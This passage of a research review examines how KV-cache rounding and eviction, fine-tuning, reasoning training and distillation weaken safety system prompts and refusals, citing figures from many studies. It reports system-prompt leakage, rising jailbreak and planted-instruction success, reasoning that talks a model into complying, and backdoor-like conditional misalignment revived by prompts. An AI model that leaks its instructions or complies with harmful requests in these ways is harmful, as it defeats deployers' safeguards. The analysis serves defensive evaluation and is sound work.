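| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 42 | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.2% | 91.8% → 97.9% |

With the cache compressed to 4 bits and the prompt in place, eight of the nine models lost at most 1.4% of their refusals, roughly as the carry-over view predicts, but Qwen-2.5-7B lost 80%. At 2 bits, the prompt lowered the flip rate on five models and raised it on four, which fits the pairing view better.

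Xu and colleagues attribute the split to how widely refusal is spread across a model's layers. The safety prompt adds entries to the cache, and rounding corrupts those entries too. If many layers contribute to refusing, some of the prompt's signal still gets through. If refusal depends on a few layers, the extra entries just add noise to those layers.

The layer counts support this only loosely. Neither Mistral-Small-24B nor Gemma-2-9B has a sensitive layer, yet at 2 bits the prompt cut Mistral-Small's flip rate by 33 points and raised Gemma's by 6. Xu and colleagues describe Mistral-Small's refusals as spread evenly over all 40 layers and Gemma's as concentrated, a difference the count does not capture. The dividing line also falls between Phi's nine sensitive layers and Qwen's eight, a thin margin for a rule drawn from nine models.

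### Turning flip rates into levels and gains

The prompt changes how many requests a model refuses at full precision, so the two flip rates have different denominators, and subtracting one from the other does not measure the prompt's gain.

At 16 bits, Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 requests without the prompt. The published percentages imply that it refused about 512 with the prompt, since 3, 14 and 230 lost refusals out of 512 reproduce all three of its reported rates. Rounding to 4 bits therefore removed 50 of 328 refusals (15.2%) without the prompt and 3 of about 512 (0.6%) with it. The prompt had added about 184 refusals, and the rounding undid at most three of them.

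The flip rate also counts changes in only one direction. Without the prompt, the 4-bit cache turned 50 of Mistral-7B's refusals into answers but also turned 44 answers into refusals, so total refusals fell only from 328 to 322. Kaya saw similar two-way changes with rounded weights.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the denominators are much closer, at 515 refusals without the prompt and about 518 with it. The table below converts both models' results into the terms used for other changes, counting every reply that is not a refusal as harmful. Some cells give a range because the flip rate excludes the few requests that the model already answered at 16 bits.

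| Model and cache | Without the prompt | With the prompt (level) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 16 bits | 36.9% | 1.5% | 35 points |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 38.1% | 0.6% to 2.1% | 36 to 38 points |
| Mistral-7B, 2 bits | 82.3% | 44% to 46% | 37 to 38 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 16 bits | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.0% | about 80% | about 10 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 2 bits | 79.8% | about 90% | about −10 points |

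The safety prompt's gain on Mistral-7B hardly changes between 16 bits and 2 bits, but the model's rate of answering harmful requests is about 30 times higher at 2 bits. A deployer who measured only the gain would conclude that the prompt's protection had survived compression. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the prompt made almost no difference at full precision because the model already refused nearly all harmful requests. At 4 bits the gain rose to about 10 points, but the model still answered four out of five harmful requests.

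The same conversion does not work for Llama-3.1-8B, because its published rates do not fit any single count of refusals. Even on the reading most favourable to the prompt, the model at 2 bits answered at least 69% of the requests with the prompt and 59% without it, so the prompt seems to have done harm.

The Qwen-2.5-7B results need further caution because the model had largely stopped working. At 4 bits, it failed most tests of simple instructions. On a different set of requests, it refused 97% of the harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with answering 90% of harmful ones unless many replies were gibberish that the classifier had to guess how to label. However, human annotators who treated garbled text as a refusal got almost the same flip rate for Qwen-2.5-7B, which is evidence against this explanation, though they labelled only 200 replies across four models.

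Xu and colleagues report no results on harmless requests with the safety prompt in place, so the prompt's effect on over-refusal is unknown, but it could be considerable. Even without the prompt, rounding Llama-3.1-8B's cache to 3 bits raised its refusals of harmless requests from 7.6% to 30.4%.

### The rounding method matters as much as the number of bits

These tests used a simple method that sets one scale for each token's key or value, based on its smallest and largest numbers. Suppose the numbers in a key run from 0 to 15. At 4 bits the steps are 1 apart, so 0.2 and 0.4 both become 0. One very large number can therefore erase the differences between all the small ones, including any that refusal depends on.

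A method called KIVI avoids much of this by giving each position in the key its own scale. Without a safety prompt, it cut Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's at 2 bits from 58.1% to 17.6%. Keeping Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its flip rate even more, to 1.9%, while the cache took only 7% more memory. Those two tests concern the models' own refusals, but they suggest that the harm from a rounded cache depends heavily on details that a hosting company's customers would rarely see.

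"8-bit" can refer to several number formats. When Xu and colleagues stored the cache in evenly spaced 8-bit steps, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. They then ran the same model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache in FP8, and sent it 100 harmful requests with no safety prompt. FP8 is a family of 8-bit formats that use some bits for a number's size and the rest for its digits.

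| Cache format | Bits for digits | Requests refused | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 99 | – |
| FP8, e4m3 | 3 | 93 | 7 of 99 |
| FP8, e5m2 | 2 | 69 | 30 of 99 |

With the e4m3 format, the model gained one new refusal, bringing its total to 93 rather than 92. This evidence comes from a real serving program but covers only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which was by far the most fragile of the nine at 4 bits. Xu and colleagues call cache rounding "a production default" in vLLM and two similar programs, but in their own vLLM test the automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits.

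### Perplexity is a poor guide to refusals

Engineers usually check a compressed cache by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In Xu and colleagues' headline result, for Mistral-7B at 4 bits without a safety prompt, perplexity rose by only 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37, while 15.2% of refusals flipped.

In that case, the new refusals almost made up for the lost ones, so Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example. Its perplexity rose by about a quarter, from 5.30 to 6.66, and its refusals fell from 91.9% of requests to 74.6%. Gemma-2-9B's perplexity rose by half at the same precision, but its refusals fell by less than a percentage point. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose nearly fivefold, and it refused slightly more than before. An engineer who chose the build with the smallest rise in perplexity would have picked Yi, which had the largest drop in refusals.

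At low precision, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 1,800 at 6 bits and 45,000 at 4 bits, so anyone who checked it would have noticed the failure. In Yi-1.5-9B, the safety prompt repaired most of the damage, reducing the flip rate at 3 bits from 20.1% to 3.1%.

### Discarding entries

Eviction saves memory by deleting whole entries. According to *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), some methods do this once, around when the model reads the prompt, and others keep deleting as the model writes. Many always keep the most recent tokens, along with the first few, which models tend to weight heavily whatever they contain, and use a score to choose what else to keep.

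Whether a safety prompt is at risk depends on which tokens the compression method always keeps. *EpiKV* (2026) compares several methods on this point. Some protect the whole prompt, while H2O protects only the first few tokens and the recent ones, and ThinKV protects only the recent ones. A system prompt at the start of a long conversation is safe under the first kind of method but can lose tokens under H2O or ThinKV, even if all of them delete the same share of the cache.

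In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when compression deletes parts of the system prompt. Providers have a good reason to compress this prompt, since the same one comes before every query. The researchers ran five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt combined a defence, which told the model not to disclose its instructions and to reply "I can't assist with that request" if asked about them, with a directive, which contained ordinary instructions on how to answer. A user either made a normal request or asked the model to repeat its instructions, and the researchers measured how much of the directive appeared in the reply.

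The models leaked little with the full cache. As eviction removed more of the system prompt, they kept following the directive well but began to reveal it. With StreamingLLM, one of the five methods, leakage rose sharply and then fell again at very high compression, because eviction had by then removed the text the model would have leaked. A deployer checking whether the product still did its job would have seen almost no change while the defence was failing.

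This tests a prompt's effect, since the models withheld the text because they were instructed to. It doesn't cover harmful requests, which a model can refuse because of its training.

### Eviction bias and the order of instructions

The defence failed first mainly because the methods deleted more of it, which Chen, Geh and colleagues call eviction bias. StreamingLLM shows this most clearly, because it keeps the first four tokens and as many of the latest ones as fit. If a system prompt had a 60-token defence followed by a 140-token directive, and the cache had room for 100 entries, StreamingLLM would keep the first 4 tokens of the defence (7%) and the last 96 of the directive (69%).

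The other methods choose differently:

- SnapKV lets the last few tokens vote on which earlier ones to keep. If those tokens belong to the directive, they tend to favour the rest of the directive.
- H2O keeps tokens that later tokens attend to most. Tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, which again favours whatever comes last.
- TOVA kept more of the defence in either position. Chen, Geh and colleagues speculate that its commanding tone made it stand out.
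- K-Norm deleted the two parts at nearly equal rates but still leaked badly, apparently because it deleted the wrong tokens within each part.

Placing the defence after the directive protected the defence better, but the models then followed the directive less well. Reversing the order did not exactly reverse the results, which also varied by method and model. A deployer could therefore try moving a safety rule to the end of the system prompt, which is easy to do, but would have to check how well the model still follows the rest of the prompt.

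Fair eviction is a more deliberate remedy. The software divides the system prompt into its instructions and deletes the same share of each. If instruction X has n_X tokens and the method keeps b_X of them, and likewise for Y, the rule is:

- b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

In the invented example, fair eviction would keep about 30 tokens of the defence and 70 of the directive. Chen, Geh and colleagues scored each change by averaging the rise in directive accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40% to 70% of the entries deleted, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on the Llama model and 0.18 on the Qwen model. It improved the other four methods, which are less biased, by less than 0.05.

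A safety rule may matter more than a rule about formatting, so an equal share is also an odd target for it. Chen, Geh and colleagues instead protected the key phrase of the defence from deletion, which improved all five methods on Qwen by 0.07 to 0.17. On Llama, the benefit was large only for StreamingLLM. Someone has to choose the phrase, and the protected tokens take up space that other instructions need.

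*Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) makes a related case for reserving cache space at both ends of the input. Without reserved space, eviction removed the markers that show where instructions and questions begin, and the best method scored 0.038 for answer quality, compared with 0.315 with a full cache, a loss that would be hard to miss. The reserved space in one test was 26 entries at each end, enough for a one-line instruction but not for a typical company's safety prompt.

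### When the model refuses without the prompt

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, tested eviction on 200 harmful requests, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt. They put 2,048 tokens of harmless filler between the system prompt and each request to imitate a long conversation or a set of retrieved documents. After Qwen2.5-3B processed the full input, the software kept only the first four cache entries and the last 30%, which must have deleted nearly all of the safety prompt.

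A classifier found almost no effect. With the safety prompt, harmful answers fell from 1.0% under the full cache to 0.5% after eviction. Without it, they rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rate was therefore 0.5 points higher with the prompt than without it before eviction, and 2 points lower after eviction. But these figures rest on between one and five replies out of 200, so the differences could easily be chance. The model already refused these requests without the prompt, so there was no real benefit for eviction to remove.

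Unlike the classifier, a phrase list showed a large drop in refusals with the safety prompt, from 98.0% to 80.5%, because the model had begun to decline without using the usual phrases. Human labels agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 disputed cases. The phrase-list rate fell slightly more without the safety prompt, so losing the prompt was not the main cause of the change in wording.

On 200 requests from the standard HarmBench set, with the safety prompt in place, the classifier did find a rise in harmful answers after eviction, from 3.0% to 7.5%. There was no matching run without the prompt, so either the prompt's effect or the model's own refusals may have weakened. Other research shows that eviction can affect those refusals. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) found that one eviction method raised the success rate of a jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B from 30% to 63%. *When Efficiency Meets Safety*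 (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that compression made some attacks fail and others succeed more often.

SnapKV, which had kept too little of the defence in the leakage tests, left refusals unchanged here by both measures, probably because the cache was compressed at a different point. In the leakage tests, Chen, Geh and colleagues compressed the system prompt before any question arrived, so SnapKV used tokens from the directive to choose which entries to keep. Chen, Zhou and colleagues compressed after the model had read the harmful request, so the choice depended on tokens at the end of the input, where the request was.

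The effect of eviction also depended on input length. The phrase-list score was unchanged with no filler and fell by only 3 points with 512 tokens. A deployer who tests eviction only with short, single requests could therefore see no change, then run the model on conversations long enough for the safety prompt to be evicted. For rounding, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found no steady increase in damage as they added up to 8,192 tokens of filler.

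## Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained each model five times on each collection, changing only the random seed, and sent every version 440 harmful requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. When they trained the Llama model on its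 own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less, so most of the increase seems to come from the new content rather than from training itself.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that many such studies choose their training settings arbitrarily and never check whether the model improved at anything. For example, when Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the Alpaca dataset, its win rate on a test of general answer quality fell from 83% to about 26%, so no one would have had a reason to use the fine-tuned model.

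Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up worse on average. Some of the apparent harm was a judging error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter began answering harmful requests the same way, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

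So harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but not always, and the loss can depend on when training stops. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, offer a partial explanation. They deliberately trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and used the change in its weights to define a harmful direction, V, scaled to length 1. Then they trained the original model on harmless data and tracked how far its weights, θ, had moved that way by step t:

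- drift = (θₜ − θ₀) · V

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the drift grew quickly at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then grew more slowly, but the score fell below 1. If other models behave like this, a deployer who trains a little longer than last time could lose far more safety than they would expect from the extra training.

None of these studies compares results with and without a safety prompt, so they measure only H(M).

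### Training with and without the safety prompt

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a safety prompt. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three random seeds. They included Meta's safety prompt in every training example for one version and used the plain chat template for another. They then sent both versions 400 direct requests for help with malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, with and without the prompt. They repeated the procedure for the self-reminder and the in-context defence.

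Before any training, the model answered 2.75% of the requests without Meta's prompt and none with it. Each cell below gives the harmful-answer rate without the safety prompt, then with it, and the gain in brackets.

| Safety prompt | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 11.00% → 1.08% (+9.9 points) | 6.83% → 18.08% (−11.3 points) |
| Self-reminder | 11.00% → 0.17% (+10.8) | 12.42% → 21.50% (−9.1) |
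| In-context defence | 11.00% → 0.42% (+10.6) | 19.17% → 27.58% (−8.4) |

The safety prompt removed at least 90% of the harmful answers when it was absent from training, but increased them when it was present. The model trained with Meta's prompt answered about 72 of the 400 requests with the prompt in place, and would have answered about 27 without it. The same reversal appeared with all three defences, so Meta's wording is unlikely to be the cause.

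Developers can easily make the mistake of fine-tuning with the safety prompt in every example. They normally train a model on the same format they will use in the product, because a mismatch can hurt performance, and those who care about safety might include the safety prompt for that reason too. The "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" method leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it at deployment.

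The method reduces accuracy somewhat. With Meta's prompt at test time, the model solved 30.00% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning without the prompt and 33.51% after fine-tuning with it. Before fine-tuning, it solved 20.32% without the prompt and 6.52% with it, so most of the benefit of training remained. Accuracy on mathematics would fall if the model refused mathematics problems, but it is weak evidence of whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

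The attack success rate depended heavily on the test requests. The version trained and tested with Meta's prompt had a rate of 0.32% on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, but 18.08% on the 400 requests, which Lyu and colleagues had assembled from categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail. A deployer who checked only AdvBench would have found almost no failures.

The method also gives weaker protection against jailbreaks. Lyu and colleagues added strings of characters, optimised to break Llama 2, to 100 harmful requests. After fine-tuning without Meta's prompt, using the prompt at test time cut the attacks' success rate from 37% to 15%, but the rate with the prompt had been 2% before fine-tuning.

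### Why a safety prompt can make things worse

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to comply from seemingly harmless examples, and that it is most likely to comply when the input looks like those examples. Mathematics training teaches the model to answer directly every time. If Meta's prompt came before each of those answers, the prompt could become a cue to answer directly.

The model gave harmful answers nearly three times as often with the safety prompt as without it. This fits the cue explanation much better than the simpler one, that the model learned to ignore the prompt because the safety text had no bearing on any of the mathematics problems. A model that ignored the prompt would give harmful answers at the same rate with and without it.

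Using different templates for training and testing is not enough to protect the model, however. Lyu and colleagues also used the Alpaca template, which introduces the request as an instruction and doesn't mention safety. The model trained on the plain chat template gave harmful answers to 11.00% of requests in that template and 20.50% in the Alpaca one. The safety text must therefore provide some of the protection. The worst chat result, 46.42%, came from using the Alpaca template for both training and testing, as Qi and colleagues had done in 2023.

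The layout of a safety prompt may matter as much as its meaning. In a model trained with Meta's prompt, switching to the self-reminder gave a rate of 6.92%, about the same as using no prompt (6.83%), while switching to the in-context defence cut the rate to 1.58%. Meta's prompt and the self-reminder both put text between Llama 2's system-prompt markers, whereas the in-context defence looks like an earlier exchange in the conversation. A deployer who has trained with the safety prompt could try a defence with a different layout before retraining.

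Research on deliberately harmful training data gives this account some support. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with code that had hidden security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time under a standard test. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, as in the code examples. The model had kept the bad behaviour, which appeared far more often when the prompt resembled the training format.

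A closer parallel is inoculation prompting. A developer trains the model with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour depends on the prompt, and then removes the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented this kind of broad misbehaviour once the prompt was gone. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts of a similar form could bring the behaviour back, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the training prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between random seeds. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revived the behaviour most strongly were those that produced internal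 states closest to the training prompt's.

If a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger bad behaviour, it is less surprising that a request to be safe can trigger compliance. These experiments are only an analogy, since their training data was harmful by design, unlike mathematics problems, and they did not test a deployer's safety prompt.

### Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and other training data

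Lyu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment on two other models. The table shows harmful-answer rates on the same 400 requests.

| Model and training | Without Meta's prompt | With it (level) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 50.00% | 4.50% | 45.5 points |
| Mistral 7B, trained without the prompt | 77.25% | 19.00% | 58.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with the prompt | 74.00% | 48.00% | 26.0 |
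| GPT-3.5 Turbo, before training | 27.25% | 0.75% | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained without the prompt | 22.75% | 4.50% | 18.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained with the prompt | 36.25% | 27.00% | 9.3 |

Leaving the prompt out of training was again much safer, and it lowered mathematics accuracy by less than a point on each model. But the prompt never did harm on these models; it only helped less after they had been trained with it.

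One possible reason is that Llama 2 already refused most of the requests without a safety prompt. The original model answered only 2.75% of them, compared with 27.25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for Mistral. After training with the prompt, the gains were −11 points for Llama 2, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26 for Mistral. When the cue is missing, Llama 2 may fall back on its own strong refusals, while Mistral has few. This is a guess from three models, but it is testable, and if correct it would be bad news for deployers of modern models that already refuse well without a prompt.

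"Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" also did not fully preserve safety on these two models. Mistral's level rose from 4.5% to 19%, even though its gain increased, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's level rose from 0.75% to 4.5%.

The size of the effect on Llama 2 varied with the training data. Lyu and colleagues also trained the model on ChatDoctor, a collection of real conversations between patients and doctors. After training with the safety prompt, the harmful-answer rate was 1.75% without the prompt and 3.75% with it. The reversal persisted, but a deployer would need a large test to detect a difference of two percentage points.

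Another common precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the mathematics problems. In a single run that used Meta's prompt in both training and testing, this cut the harmful-answer rate on the 400 test requests from 15.75% to 2.5%. But the added requests closely resembled the test requests, since most were also one-sentence demands.

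Lyu and colleagues therefore wrote 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The model trained and tested with the prompt complied with 38% of these, and with 12% after the refusal examples were added. The model trained without the prompt but tested with it complied with 5% without refusal examples and 4% with them. With only 100 requests and one run, the gap between 12% and 4% is only weak evidence. But a few refusal examples clearly don't cover every form a harmful request can take, and leaving the prompt out of training, which requires no refusal examples, did at least as well here.

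### Reasoning-tuned models

All three models date from 2023. Many newer ones have had reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This might help, because the model can use those steps to identify a harmful request and refer back to its instructions.

Most of the evidence on models' own refusals suggests the opposite. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on harmful requests with no safety prompt. Qwen3's reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights.

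| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model could be chance. Also counting harmful content in the reasoning, which users of open models can often read, widened the gap. Serving settings are part of a build, so a deployer who switches reasoning on changes the build, just as retraining does.

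Latif and colleagues also compared two branches of OLMo 3, an open model, that start from the same base. On one set of harmful requests, the final reasoning version gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary chat version. The two branches were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the only cause. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how such failures can happen after training on harmless reasoning problems. Models became more compliant in general, and their reasoning could lead them to answer instead of refusing, for instance by concluding that a request was less harmful than it looked. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely fixed this.

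Reasoning training can also weaken instruction following, which safety prompts depend on. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematical reasoning and found that they got better at solving problems but no better at following instructions, and often worse. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning before answering can make them miss simple constraints, such as a minimum word count. As in the tests of quantized models, the user did not oppose these instructions, so the results suggest that safety prompts may weaken, but do not show it.

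I have no basis here for predicting whether Lyu's reversal occurs in reasoning models.

### Does a student still obey the prompt?

Deployers should compare a distilled model with the model it replaces. That is the large teacher model if they are moving from it to its student, or the original small model if they have trained a model they already use on a teacher's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, could replace either DeepSeek-R1 or an ordinary Llama model.

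Lyu and colleagues ran what amounts to a direct test of the second case, though they present it as fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 on 600,000 examples from OpenOrca, a dataset of questions with answers written by ChatGPT or GPT-4.

| Llama 2 | Without Meta's prompt | With it (level) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.75% | 0.75% | 2.0 points |
| Trained without the prompt | 36.25% | 2.50% | 33.8 |
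| Trained with the prompt | 18.50% | 21.50% | −3.0 |

The student trained without the safety prompt had lost most of its own caution but still followed the prompt when given it. The student trained with the prompt got no clear benefit from it, since the three-point rise is only 12 requests and could be chance. There was no trade-off in this case either, because the student trained without the prompt also scored higher on science questions. This is one run on an old model, but it is the clearest sign that a student can lose its own refusals and still respond to a safety prompt.

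Newer work on distillation tests only unprompted refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on harmless requests from the Dolly dataset. Each student learned partly from the dataset's answers and partly by matching a larger teacher model's next-token probabilities. The training text used the model's chat template in one condition and was plain text in the other. All tests in the table used the chat template. Each cell gives attack success on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and then HarmBench.

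| Student | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% / 12.2% | 27.4% / 29.8% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 19.2% / 14.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3% / 17.7% | 34.9% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

Safety was worse for every student when the training and test formats matched, much as Lyu and colleagues had found. Plain-text training partly hid the damage instead of preventing it. Attack success on plain-text SORRY-Bench requests was 41.0% for the Gemma student distilled on plain text, compared with 19.9% for the original model. But the students distilled with the chat template became less safe in both formats, so the effects of distillation are not always limited to the training format.

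The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.4% when both teacher and student used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student used it, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but the combination appears to matter most.

Their internal measurements are more relevant to safety prompts. Distillation with the chat template shifted the refusal direction much further than plain-text distillation did (cosine similarity to the original of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with at least 0.97). In the Gemma student, chat-template distillation also halved the distance between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts rely on a model's existing ability to tell such requests apart. A student that has lost some of that ability may respond less well to a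 safety prompt or refuse everything, but testing this would require adding a prompt to these students.

### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek released several small models trained on the reasoning of its large model R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that one of these distilled models was less safe in every safety test than the model it was built from, and concluded that developers need to repeat safety training after distilling. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a safety prompt.

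*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) comes closer. It gave models a main task along with text containing an unrelated instruction they were supposed to ignore, and tested them with and without a reminder in the prompt to stick to the main task. Three of the models are Qwen models distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B is a separate reasoning model.

| Model | Ignored the planted instruction, no reminder | With the reminder | Improvement |
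|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 0 points |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 14.0 |

The reminder did nothing for the smallest student and helped the larger ones moderately. A deployer who wrote it for the 32B model and then moved to the 7B model to save money would have lost its whole effect. The smaller model would still have ignored more of the planted instructions, perhaps because it was less inclined to act on them to begin with. The test covers planted instructions rather than harmful requests. It also doesn't include the Qwen models as they were before distillation, so it cannot show whether distillation weakened their response to the reminder.

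The same experiments suggest why a prompt may have only a weak effect on these models. While reasoning, the models attended mostly to their own earlier reasoning and much less to the input. Adding the reminder to the start of the reasoning as well raised the share of planted instructions that the 32B model ignored from 46.2% to 66.4%. By the time such a model answers, it may be attending very little to a safety prompt at the top of a long input.

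### When only the teacher had the prompt

Suppose a developer collects answers from a teacher, T, that has a safety prompt, s, and trains a student on the requests and answers alone. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would answer each request x with the same probabilities as the prompted teacher:

- P(answer | x) for the student = P(answer | x, s) for the teacher

The student's harmful-answer rate without any prompt would then equal the teacher's rate, H(T,s). Adding the prompt to the student might lower the rate little further, because the prompt's effect would already be in the weights.

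Distillation can pass on the effect of a safety prompt only if the training requests include harmful ones. A teacher model answers a mathematics problem in much the same way with or without a safety prompt, so a student trained only on mathematics can learn almost nothing of the prompt's effect. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used harmful requests and prompted DeepSeek-R1 to consider safety as it wrote the training answers. According to Latif and colleagues, training on an improved version of that data cut average attack success on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 63.3% to 6.7%.

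Distillation from a cautious teacher can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to make them resist jailbreaks in several languages, but they became more vulnerable. Jailbreaks had succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time. The proposed explanation is that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses, but the students may equally have forgotten some of their own safety training, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Removing harmful answers from the data may not prevent students from becoming less safe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which students picked up an altered teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

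Deployers are perhaps most likely to get into trouble when they save real conversations from a large model, including the system prompt, and use them to train a cheaper one. If nearly all of those conversations are harmless, this recreates the condition in which Llama 2's safety prompt backfired. To avoid this, deployers can remove the safety text from the training examples and keep the rest of the system prompt. Lyu and colleagues did this in the ChatDoctor experiment, keeping the instruction "You are a doctor" in both training and testing. When they added the safety text for testing, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, compared with 3.75% when the safety text had also been in the training examples.

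## Do trained-in rules, steering and outside filters last longer?

Supporters of the patch view want something sturdier than a safety prompt. A developer could train the rule into the model's weights, steer the model's internal state towards refusal while it runs, or add a separate filter around the model. None of the studies below compares these safeguards with a prompt under the same change to the same model. They show how well trained refusals, steering and filters survive changes on their own, but do not measure how much a safety prompt improves safety.

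### Training the rule into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it is not. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2021. They had a long prompt of example conversations that made a model act as a helpful and harmless assistant, and they wanted the same behaviour without spending input space on the prompt every time. A developer with a safety prompt would follow these steps:

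1. Collect requests, including harmful ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous.
2. Put the safety prompt in front of each request and record the model's answer.
3. Discard bad answers, such as refusals of harmless requests.
4. Delete the safety prompt from the records and train the same model to give those answers to the bare requests.

The 2021 version matched next-token probabilities instead of written answers. With s as the prompt, p₀ as the original model and p_θ as the model in training, it minimised:

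- loss = D_KL(p₀(text | s) ‖ p_θ(text))

D_KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. Perfect training would reproduce the old level, H(M,s), without the prompt, as it would for a student trained on a prompted teacher's answers. The model would also copy the prompt's faults, including over-refusal, unless the third step removed them. For Llama 2, Meta kept an answer written with the safety prompt only if a scoring model scored it higher than the ordinary answer. OpenAI used a variant in 2024, in which a model generated reasoning about safety rules in its prompt and was then trained on that reasoning with the rules removed.

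A trained-in rule isn't stored in the KV cache, so eviction cannot delete it. But it exists in only one set of weights. A deployer who moves to another model can copy a prompt across in seconds but has to redo the training, which is possible only if the new provider offers fine-tuning. Providers can retire their own hotfixes because they also train the next model.

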